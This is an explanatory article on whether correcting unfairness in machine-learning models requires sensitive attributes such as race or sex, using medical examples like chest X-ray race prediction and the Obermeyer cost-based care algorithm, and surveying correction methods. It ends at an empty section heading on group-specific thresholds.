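# Does correcting unfairness in AI require sensitive attributes? The general problem and the case of medical data

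## What is a sensitive attribute, and where could a fairness correction use one?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how predictive models treat different groups of people and how to correct a model that serves some groups worse than others. These models learn from past cases. Banks use them to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to estimate who is ill or likely to become ill. A model can be accurate on average and still make far more mistakes about women than about men, or about Black patients than about White patients.

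Researchers disagree about what data a fairness correction needs. Some hold that correcting a gap between groups requires data on who belongs to which group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and finds that most existing methods do rely on such data. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) starts from the position that fairness should not depend on data that regulations may bar from decisions and that people may not wish to disclose. Medicine looks like a special case because hospitals routinely collect attributes such as age, sex and ethnicity, and doctors already use them in diagnosis and treatment. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for its own method.

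### Attributes, labels and proxies

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, age, race, ethnicity or disability, on which unequal treatment is a moral or legal concern. There is no fixed list. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers 467 papers, of which 56% examined race or ethnicity, 52% sex or gender, and 30% age. Socioeconomic status, skin tone, language and place of treatment came up less often. Which attribute matters depends on the task. Skin tone is an obvious candidate for a model that diagnoses skin disease from photographs, since dark skin is often scarce in the training photographs.

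A group label is the value of a sensitive attribute recorded for one person, and it can be missing, out of date or wrong. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) used the most frequently recorded race for patients who had been admitted several times, and left patients with missing values out of the race comparisons.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of zip code, which correlates strongly with race in the United States. Occupation can be a proxy for gender, as the textbook chapter *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* notes. A developer who has no group labels may try to guess them from proxies such as surnames and postcodes. These guesses are called inferred group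 labels.

A group-blind model does not receive the sensitive attribute as an input when it is in use. The term is slightly misleading, since developers can make full use of group labels while they build the model. A group-aware model has an output or a decision threshold that depends directly on the attribute when the model is in use. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. In its "attribute-aware" setting the attribute is available at training and at prediction, and in its "attribute-blind" setting it is available only at training.

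### A screening model and 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital tests a screening model on 1,000 patients whose true condition it already knows. The model flags the patients it classifies as sick. Group A has 800 patients and group B has 200, and in each group one patient in five is sick.

| | Group A | Group B | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sick | 160 | 40 | 200 |
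| Sick and flagged | 128 | 24 | 152 |
| Healthy and flagged | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of patients flagged | 24% | 20% | 23.2% |

Sensitivity, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of sick patients whom the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. Overall sensitivity is 152 out of 200, or 76%, which is close to the figure for group A because four-fifths of the sick patients are in that group. Group B has one-fifth of the sick patients but a third of the missed cases, 16 out of 48.

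Without the first two columns, the hospital could not see the gap. It would know only that the model found 152 of the 200 sick patients, which is compatible with any result in group B. The model could have found all 40 sick patients in group B and 112 in group A, or none in group B and 152 in group A. Computing the 60% requires group labels or some substitute for them.

Even with the labels, people can disagree about whether these figures are unfair, because there are several measures of fairness. Demographic parity asks that the share of people who receive a positive decision be the same in every group. Write Ŷ = 1 for a flag, Y = 1 for a patient who is in fact sick, and G for the group label. The condition is then

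P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

The screening model misses demographic parity by four percentage points, because it flags 24% of one group and 20% of group B. The hospital could close this gap by flagging eight more healthy people in group B, but this would not find any more cases of illness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, similarly objected that demographic parity allows a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the percentages match. They also pointed out that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the true outcome is more common in one group.

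They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares people whose true condition is the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The false-positive rate (y = 0) and the true-positive rate (y = 1) must both be equal across groups. The screening model has a false-positive rate of 10% in each group, but its true-positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, so it fails this test. It also fails equal opportunity, a weaker version that requires only equal true-positive rates. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* (2025) reports that clinical studies mostly use one of these two measures, and describes the selection of a measure as a policy choice. The harms of a missed case and a false alarm differ between intensive care and routine screening.

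Calibration applies to models that output a probability. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 people a 20% risk of diabetes, about 20 of them will develop it, and calibration across groups requires this to hold within each group. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of calibration across groups in the Framingham Offspring Risk Score, a tool for predicting type 2 diabetes, which tended to underestimate risk in Black people and overestimate it in White people. The table doesn't show whether the screening model is calibrated, because checking that requires the probabilities behind the flags. A score that is calibrated in each group will generally violate equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues cite this result from work published at about the same time as theirs.

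Worst-group performance is the model's performance on the group it serves least well. In this example, worst-group sensitivity is 60%. This measure guards against satisfying the other measures by making the model worse for one group. If the hospital made the model worse for group A until it found only 96 of the 160 sick patients there, sensitivity would be 60% in both groups and equal opportunity would hold exactly, but the model would miss 32 more cases and nobody in group B would benefit. This is called levelling down. A model that flags nobody also satisfies equal opportunity, because its sensitivity is 0% in both groups. For such reasons, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, regard a minimum sensitivity for every group as more clinically relevant than equal sensitivity, though they note that equal opportunity is the more common choice in the field.

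### The stages at which group labels can enter

The question of whether fairness needs the sensitive attribute differs at each stage of a model's life, because each stage involves attribute labels for different people and uses them for a different purpose. For example, a developer may have labels for thousands of past patients but none for a new patient.

Measuring a gap between groups requires group labels and true outcomes for a sample of people, but the model itself does not need the labels. This use of the attribute is the hardest to give up, and research that avoids the attribute elsewhere tends to keep it here. Majumdar and colleagues, for instance, trained models on photographs of faces without using labels for gender or age, then used those labels to check whether the gaps had narrowed. The labels often do not exist. Only two of the six public chest X-ray collections that Lotfinia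 and colleagues used included patients' race.

The sample also has to be large enough. With 40 sick patients in group B, the 60% in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. Lotfinia and colleagues add that in a finite sample, the measured gap between the best- and worst-served groups will be above zero even if the model serves all groups equally well, so a small gap may be due to chance.

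Labels can also help locate the source of a gap. Most models produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals, with one threshold for all patients. They found no statistically significant difference between race groups in ranking, meaning how reliably a model gives higher scores to images with a finding than to images without it, in any model at either hospital. But false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. Some groups' scores were higher overall, which a change of threshold can address without retraining. The gap in the screening example is harder to correct. The false-positive rates are equal but the sensitivities are not, so at that false-positive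 rate the model is worse at telling sick from healthy patients in group B. A lower threshold for group B would find more of its sick patients but also raise more false alarms among its healthy ones.

A correction made during training uses the group labels of past cases. A developer can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, so that the model is penalised for differences between groups as well as for errors. Song and colleagues study corrections of this form, in which a single number sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. The model may not need the labels after training. If its only input is an X-ray, the hospital that uses it does not have to ask anyone's race.

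Developers can also use group labels when they choose a model, a separate step that is easy to overlook. They normally train many candidates and compare them on a validation set, which is data held back from training. Suppose a second screening model finds 120 of the 160 sick patients in group A and 30 of the 40 in group B, a sensitivity of 75% in each group and overall. A developer who looks only at overall sensitivity will keep the first model, which has 76%. A developer who has group labels for the validation set and chooses by worst-group performance will take the second, because its lowest group sensitivity is 75%, compared with 60% for the first.

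The second model also detects eight fewer sick patients in group A. It would therefore fail the stricter test in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which does not allow any group to have a higher error than it had under the uncorrected model. That test also requires group labels.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and considered separately whether attributes were available in training and in validation. Several of the methods need no group labels in training, but developers have generally relied on a group-labelled validation set to choose among the resulting models. A method said to work "without the attribute" may therefore still use it in validation.

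A correction applied at deployment requires the most, because it needs a group label for every new person at the moment of decision. Hardt and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind, which leaves the trained model unchanged and applies a different threshold to each group. A developer needs scores, outcomes and group labels from past cases to set the thresholds, and a user needs each new person's score and group label to apply them. The resulting system is group-aware and has no obvious way to handle a patient whose label is missing. Rystrøm and colleagues raise a practical difficulty for medical imaging. The group label is not part of the image, so someone has to supply it from elsewhere.

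Monitoring repeats the measurement after the model has gone into use, on the patients it is used on. A gap that developers closed in their own data may reopen in another hospital or another year. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own method, which uses validation data to pick the better of two models for each group. The method assumes that later patients resemble those in the validation set, and may not work as intended if they differ much. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reported in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act will require subgroup monitoring and documentation for high-risk medical devices. Even if a hospital used a group-blind model whose developers had no group labels, monitoring it this way would require the hospital to find out which of its patients belong to group B, and how many of the unflagged patients in that group turned out to be sick.

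## Does a model become fair if it never sees the attribute?

A simpler option than any of these corrections would be for the hospital in the screening example to delete the group label from its records and train the model on the remaining data. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) explains that an algorithm is fair under this approach if it does not explicitly use a protected attribute to reach a decision. By this definition, we can judge whether a model is fair from its list of inputs, without comparing results between groups.

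### The case for blindness

An old principle of justice is that like cases should be treated alike. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the modern, mathematical form of this principle to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency". If two loan applicants have the same income, debts and repayment history, a bank that refuses one of them because of race violates the principle. A model that does not receive race cannot do this, because it gives people with identical inputs the same prediction, whichever groups they belong to. An inspector can verify from the list of inputs that the model does not receive race. This requires no outcome data, and nobody has to disclose their race, which some may not want to do.

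A second argument is that sorting people by race or sex is wrong in itself, even when it makes a prediction more accurate, because it judges them as members of a group they did not choose. Haeri and Zweig (2020), in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, trace legal bans on such decisions to a history of people using these attributes to abuse others' rights. They also observe that we tend to consider a hiring panel fair when it does not know the applicants' gender or race.

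A model that receives an attribute can use it directly. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment in which Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang gave teams of language models two versions of an emergency case, a 47-year-old man with chest pain, that differed only in whether they included the word "Black". The teams triaged the version with the word as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and treated the two the same in the other three. Deleting the word would remove this effect because the two texts would be identical. It is less clear whether patients would be better off, since the experiment does not show which level of urgency was right.

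Haeri and Zweig accept the argument for withholding sensitive attributes from human panels, but not from machines. It is hard to know why a panel decided as it did, so withholding information is one of the few protections available. People can examine an algorithm's decisions for unfairness, whatever the inputs were.

The principle of treating like cases alike also gives blindness less support than it first appears to. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made the principle precise. Let M(x) be the probabilities of each outcome that a system assigns to person x, let d(x, y) be a measure of how much two people differ for the task at hand, and let D measure the difference between two sets of probabilities. They require, for every pair of people, that

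D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

If two loan applicants are at a distance of 0.1, for example, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. The result depends on the distance measure d, which someone has to choose, and a good choice may have to take group membership into account. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the most talented students in the rest of the population go into finance. An organisation that ignores group membership and looks for talent only among finance students will miss the most talented members of the minority.

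Haeri and Zweig constructed a similar example about hiring. Among the qualified applicants, the women had better university grades and the men had more years of experience. A single linear rule that ignored gender classified 97% of the men correctly but only 64% of the women, who were the smaller group. Separate rules for men and women classified everyone correctly. Because the data are invented, the example shows that ignoring a sensitive attribute can be unfair to a minority, but not how often this happens. A later section covers how much ignoring the attribute reduces accuracy on real data.

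### Redundant encoding

After the attribute is deleted from the data, other features may still jointly reveal it, even if none of them reveals much alone. Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding and describe it as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness". In their example, a social network deletes the fields for a user's sex and for whether the user is interested in men or women, but months or years of online activity would almost surely still reveal which users are gay. They cite an informal study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

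Many weak proxies can together reveal a person's group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each of 101 yes-or-no features is present in 60% of group B and 40% of group A. Someone who guesses a person's group from one feature will be right 60% of the time. If the features are independent within each group, someone who uses all of them and guesses B whenever more than half are present will be right about 98% of the time. Real features overlap, so each one adds less, but a hospital record or a browsing history may contain thousands of them. A developer who deletes the few most obvious proxies will leave most of the information about group membership in place.

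A model trained without the attribute will draw on this information if it helps to predict the outcome. Write x for everything the model does receive, Y for the outcome in the training data, and G for the group, as before. The most accurate prediction that anyone can make from x alone is

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(G = A | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, G = A) + P(G = B | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, G = B).

This is an average of the predictions for the two groups, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past decisions after removing the group label, and its loan officers approved 90% of applicants from group A but only 70% of otherwise identical applicants from group B. If an applicant's features imply a 98% chance of belonging to group B, the model will predict a 70.4% chance of approval. If they imply a 98% chance of belonging to group A, it will predict 89.6%. The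 difference is 19.2 percentage points, so the model keeps nearly all of the loan officers' 20-point bias, although nobody intended this.

People can also exploit proxies on purpose. Dwork and colleagues include redlining among the practices a fairness rule should prevent. Redlining means denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour. A redlining rule need only use addresses, so people who think sorting by race is wrong in itself, and who presumably want to condemn redlining too, cannot do so by inspecting the list of inputs.

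Under this formula, redundant encoding is harmless if applicants with the same x have the same chance of approval in both groups, because the weights then make no difference to the average. The inputs may then reveal everyone's race without race affecting the prediction.

### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that ordinary image models can predict a patient's race from an X-ray. X-rays have no race field that a developer could delete, and radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from one. The researchers trained the models to predict patients' self-reported race, mainly on three collections of chest X-rays with about 680,000 images in all. They also tested CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

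They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image from a patient of a given race than to a random image from a patient of another race. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| What the model received | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, including those from other hospitals | 0.91–0.99 |
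| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Breast density and age, without the image | 0.61 |
| Body-mass index, without the image | 0.55 |

The last three rows test possible explanations. If the models had recognised race through body build or through diseases more common in one group, those facts alone should have predicted race about as well as the images did, but their predictions were far worse.

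Gichoya and colleagues then tried to remove the information about race from the X-rays. They removed the brightest parts, to exclude bone density, and the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. They cut the image into nine parts and found that in most cases one part predicted race almost as well as the whole. When they reduced the resolution, the AUC remained above 0.95 down to 160 by 160 pixels and above chance even at 4 by 4. They also filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the result was an X-ray, but models trained on such images still predicted race well. The team never identified which features made this possible. They conclude that making an imaging model "colorblind" by removing the information about race may be impossible.

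This may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports similar tests on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, but they predicted race less well and did worse on videos from another institution. The experiments suggest that the models predicted race, to the extent they could, from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. How well leaving out race hides it from a model therefore depends on the data.

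Neither study shows that diagnostic models use race. Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race rather than disease, and they write that their work "did not establish new disparities" in performance. They argue that diagnostic models appear to use race, but they base this on earlier studies that found unequal error rates. In one of these, models that received only the chest X-ray wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than other patients. A model that relied on race could produce such a gap, but so could unreliable diagnoses in the training data or a disease that looks different in different patients. A direct test would have to change the information about race in an image without changing the signs of disease, and nobody yet knows where in the image that information is. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that imaging datasets include self-reported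 race where possible, so that developers can compare results between groups.

### An algorithm that excluded race

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known medical case in which excluding race failed to make a model fair. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm's inputs came from insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but its manufacturer had specifically excluded race. The algorithm used no images, and its unfairness may not have depended on inferring race from other data.

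The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' medical records. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and at that cut-off Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

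To estimate how this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm probably could not achieve such a large increase, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

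The fault lay in what the algorithm predicted. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but trained it to predict the following year's medical costs, a common choice in the industry. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, who at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and $4,995 respectively. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Because of this gap, accurate cost predictions underestimated how ill Black patients were. An auditor who checked only whether the cost predictions were calibrated across groups would have passed the algorithm.

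The researchers then trained three new models the same way, again without race, and changed only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model was trained to predict | Share of these patients who were Black | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
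| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the predicted outcome from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the purpose of the programme. Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but had done much less to correct the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

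The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and still excluded race from the inputs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This case, which opponents of blindness often cite, supports only part of their position. The researchers needed race data to discover the disparity, trace it to the cost label, and check that the repair had worked, but the repaired model did not need race in training or as an input. Race data on a sample may be enough for this kind of investigation. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applies a method for finding biased outcomes to the same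 problem and tests it on a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the study in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF. In November, Runquist gave a less than encouraging assessment in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026), written for the leaders of US health systems. Runquist argues that these systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

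### When leaving the attribute out helps

Adding race to the original algorithm would probably have made it worse. Since Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, a model given race as an input could have predicted those costs more accurately and ranked Black patients even lower.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. Let Y be the outcome that matters, such as illness, and Y′ the stand-in that the model learns to predict, such as cost. Let Z be a feature that the developer could leave out and X the remaining inputs. If Z enters the model linearly and affects its predictions, leaving it out is certain to improve predictions of Y whenever

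E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs, or the first is zero.

In other words, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature shifts the stand-in in one direction and the true outcome in the opposite direction or not at all. Their main example is policing. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But a model that predicts arrests will score that person as the higher risk if it receives the neighbourhood.

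Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data. They trained two models to predict cost, one with every available input and one without race, sex, age and past costs. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more Black patients and more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Because the researchers removed these inputs together, the result does not isolate the effect of removing race.

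A developer can compute the relation between the feature and the stand-in from ordinary training data. The relation between the feature and the true outcome is harder to compute, because the developer often has no record of that outcome and must rely on a smaller sample or an assumption. If the feature is race, both calculations also require race data, so the developer may need that data to justify leaving race out of the model.

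Blindness works best when the attribute affected past decisions only through prejudice and the other inputs do not reveal it. Suppose the bank's applicants with the same features are equally likely to repay regardless of group, and the features contain no information about group. If the groups are equally large, a model trained on the bank's past decisions without the group label will predict an 80% probability of approval for both groups, whereas a model with the label would have reproduced the 90% and 70%. The blind model will satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. With one weak proxy that identifies the right group 60% of the time, the predictions will be 82% and 78%, so blindness still removes most of the difference, but with the 101 proxies it removes almost none. To find out which of these situations it is in, the bank would have to try to predict its applicants' groups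 from their other features, which requires group labels for at least some of them.

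## Which correction methods need the attribute, and at what stage?

To correct a gap between groups, a developer can change the training data, the training procedure or the outputs of a finished model. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) calls these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. The choice depends partly on access, since a hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it. Most published methods change the training procedure. *FRAPPÉ* (Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 341 methods, in which more than 200 did this and only 56 changed the outputs.

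The standard methods all need group labels at some stage. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) reports that every correction algorithm in three popular toolkits (IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-if tool) requires people's true group labels. But most of the methods below do not need a new patient's group label.

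### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every case with group label g and recorded outcome y the weight

w(g, y) = P(G = g) · P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

The numerator is the share of cases expected to have this combination if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually have it. A combination rarer than expected gets a weight above 1.

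Suppose the hospital wants to train a new model on the records of 1,000 past patients. Doctors labelled 160 of the 800 patients in group A as sick, but only 20 of the 200 in group B, which is 18% of patients overall. If the label were equally common in both groups, patients labelled sick in group A would make up 0.8 × 0.18 = 14.4% of all patients. They make up 16%, so their weight is 14.4/16 = 0.9. For patients labelled sick in group B, the expected share is 3.6% and the actual share is 2%, so their weight is 1.8.

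| | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, labelled sick | 160 | 0.9 | 144 |
| Group A, labelled healthy | 640 | 1.025 | 656 |
| Group B, labelled sick | 20 | 1.8 | 36 |
| Group B, labelled healthy | 180 | 0.911 | 164 |

After weighting, 18% of each group counts as sick, and the developer trains a model on the weighted data in the ordinary way. The developer needs every past patient's group label to compute the weights, but the model does not need the group labels of new patients. Kamiran and Calders wanted this because they thought it contradictory to use the attribute in making decisions that should not depend on it.

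Some learning algorithms cannot handle weights, so Kamiran and Calders also proposed resampling, which duplicates some cases and drops others in the same proportions. They tested a version that duplicates and drops borderline cases first, using US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. A model that classified people by their seven most similar past cases predicted a high income 17.9 percentage points more often for men than for women. Deleting sex from the data lowered the gap only slightly. Resampling lowered it to 0.1 points with a modest loss of accuracy, and the model did not receive anyone's sex when making predictions.

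Reweighing treats the difference in recorded rates as a mistake in the records. This is appropriate for the hospital if the groups are equally ill and doctors missed half of the cases in group B. Kamiran and Calders describe a similar case, where researchers survey patients at different hospitals and one researcher is quicker than the others to record anxiety. Correcting for this assumes that the difference comes from the researchers rather than the patients.

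If the illness really is half as common in group B, the same weights will tend to make the model overestimate risk in group B and underestimate it in group A. Reweighing breast cancer records by sex, for example, would train the model to predict the disease equally often in men and women, although it is far rarer in men. The counts of 160 and 20 are the same in either case, so the hospital needs other evidence, such as a study that tests everyone, to know whether reweighing is appropriate.

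Even when doctors have under-recorded an illness, reweighing only partly fixes the problem. If 40 patients in group B were sick and doctors missed 20 of them, those 20 are still recorded as healthy, and the model learns from them as healthy cases.

### Constraints and penalties during training

A developer can instead limit the gap in the model's own decisions. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the most accurate model that stays within a chosen limit ε. For demographic parity, the problem is to

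minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g.

For equal opportunity, the constraint compares the same probabilities only among people with Y = 1. Each group's rate may differ from the overall rate by up to ε, so two groups' rates may differ by up to 2ε. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets on correction methods, includes this warning.

Ordinary learning algorithms cannot handle such a constraint directly, so Agarwal and colleagues turn it into a series of weighted training problems. They attach a multiplier λ to each constraint and work with the quantity

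error + Σ λₖ · (amount by which the model exceeds limit k).

The algorithm trains a model, uses the group labels to measure the gap, raises the multipliers on the constraints that the model violates, and trains again. It stops when further rounds would bring little improvement.

To narrow the gap in sensitivity in the screening example, one round might raise the penalty for missing a sick patient in group B from 1 to 1.2. Group A has four times as many sick patients, so its penalty falls by a quarter as much, from 1 to 0.95. This resembles reweighing, but the weights depend on the model's mistakes, and the developer does not have to assume that the two groups are equally ill.

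The learning algorithm receives only the cases and their costs, and the model can work without group labels at deployment. The result is usually a mixture of models from different rounds, and the system draws one at random for each new person. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) explains that allowing mixtures makes the optimisation problem convex, and so much easier to solve. The drawback is that two identical patients may receive different decisions. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a grid of costs and keeps a single model, but it is practical only when there are very few groups.

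The experiments used four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar exam results and occupation. The method generally matched or beat the alternatives, while reweighing often left a substantial gap. The method can run without the attribute at deployment, but the experiments do not show how well it performs that way, because every model received the attribute as an input to make the comparison fair.

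Their theory also indicates how many labels a developer needs. The gap among new people may exceed the limit. For most types of model, this excess shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training cases in each group, so halving it takes about four times as many labelled people. The smallest group is usually the one that has too few.

A penalty, as in the corrections that Song and colleagues study, is a softer form of constraint. The developer minimises

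prediction error + λ · gap between groups,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The two terms can use different data. A developer can compute the prediction error on all past cases and the gap only on those that have group labels.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training measures unfairness with a second model. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a predictor for the outcome together with an adversary, a model that receives the predictor's output and learns to guess the person's group. If the output helps the adversary to guess, it carries information about the group. Write L_P for the predictor's loss, a measure of its errors, and L_A for the adversary's. Training adjusts the adversary to minimise L_A and the predictor to minimise

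L_P − α · L_A.

Training therefore rewards the predictor both for predicting the outcome well and for making the adversary's guesses worse, and α sets the balance between the two. Zhang and colleagues also remove from each adjustment of the predictor any part that would help the adversary.

The adversary's inputs and training data determine which kind of fairness the method aims for. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the prediction, and for equalized odds it also receives the true outcome. For equal opportunity, the developer trains it only on people with the positive outcome. In the screening example, group B makes up one-fifth of sick patients but one-third of those missed. An adversary trained only on sick patients can therefore predict the group better if it knows who was flagged. If sensitivity were equal in both groups, that information would not help.

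On the census income data, the method brought the error rates for men and women to within about one percentage point of each other. Zhang and colleagues prove that it achieves the chosen kind of fairness if the adversary is strong enough and training converges, but they acknowledge that neural networks usually do not meet the proof's assumptions.

Adversarial training requires group labels, because the adversary learns from them. Zhang and colleagues write that developers usually give the attribute to the predictor as well, "though this is not strictly necessary". One of their examples, with artificial data, shows why it can help. The predictor receives the attribute r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u that tends to be higher when r is 1. Ordinary training gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. Adversarial training for demographic parity gave u a weight of 0.6 and r a weight of −0.6, so that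 r cancelled the information about the group in u. The corrected model needs r for every new person. A model of the same form without r could satisfy demographic parity only by ignoring u too, and it would then make the same prediction for everyone.

### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises average error, so a small group has little influence on it. The 40 sick patients in group B are only 4% of the hospital's 1,000 patients. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with a maximum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, look for the model parameters θ that

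minimise max over subgroups s of (average loss of θ on the training cases in s).

The method forms the subgroups by combining an attribute with the outcome. The hospital would have four, namely sick and healthy patients in group A and sick and healthy patients in group B. As long as sick patients in group B have the highest loss, only an improvement for them lowers the maximum. Making group A worse does not lower it, so the method does not reward levelling down, although it allows other subgroups to get worse until they reach the same loss. It needs the attribute and the outcome for every training case, but not the attribute of a new person.

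Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on telling blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the photographs showed blond men.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst-served subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large parameters | 93.5% | 86.7% |
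| Group DRO, training stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference. The neural network was large enough to classify every training photograph correctly and made mistakes only on new ones, so the method had almost no training loss to reduce in any subgroup. Penalising large parameters or stopping early prevented this perfect fit, and the choice of objective then mattered. Neither restriction helped by itself. Ordinary training reached 37.8% accuracy in the worst-served subgroup with the strong penalty and 25.0% with early stopping.

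### Different thresholds for different groups

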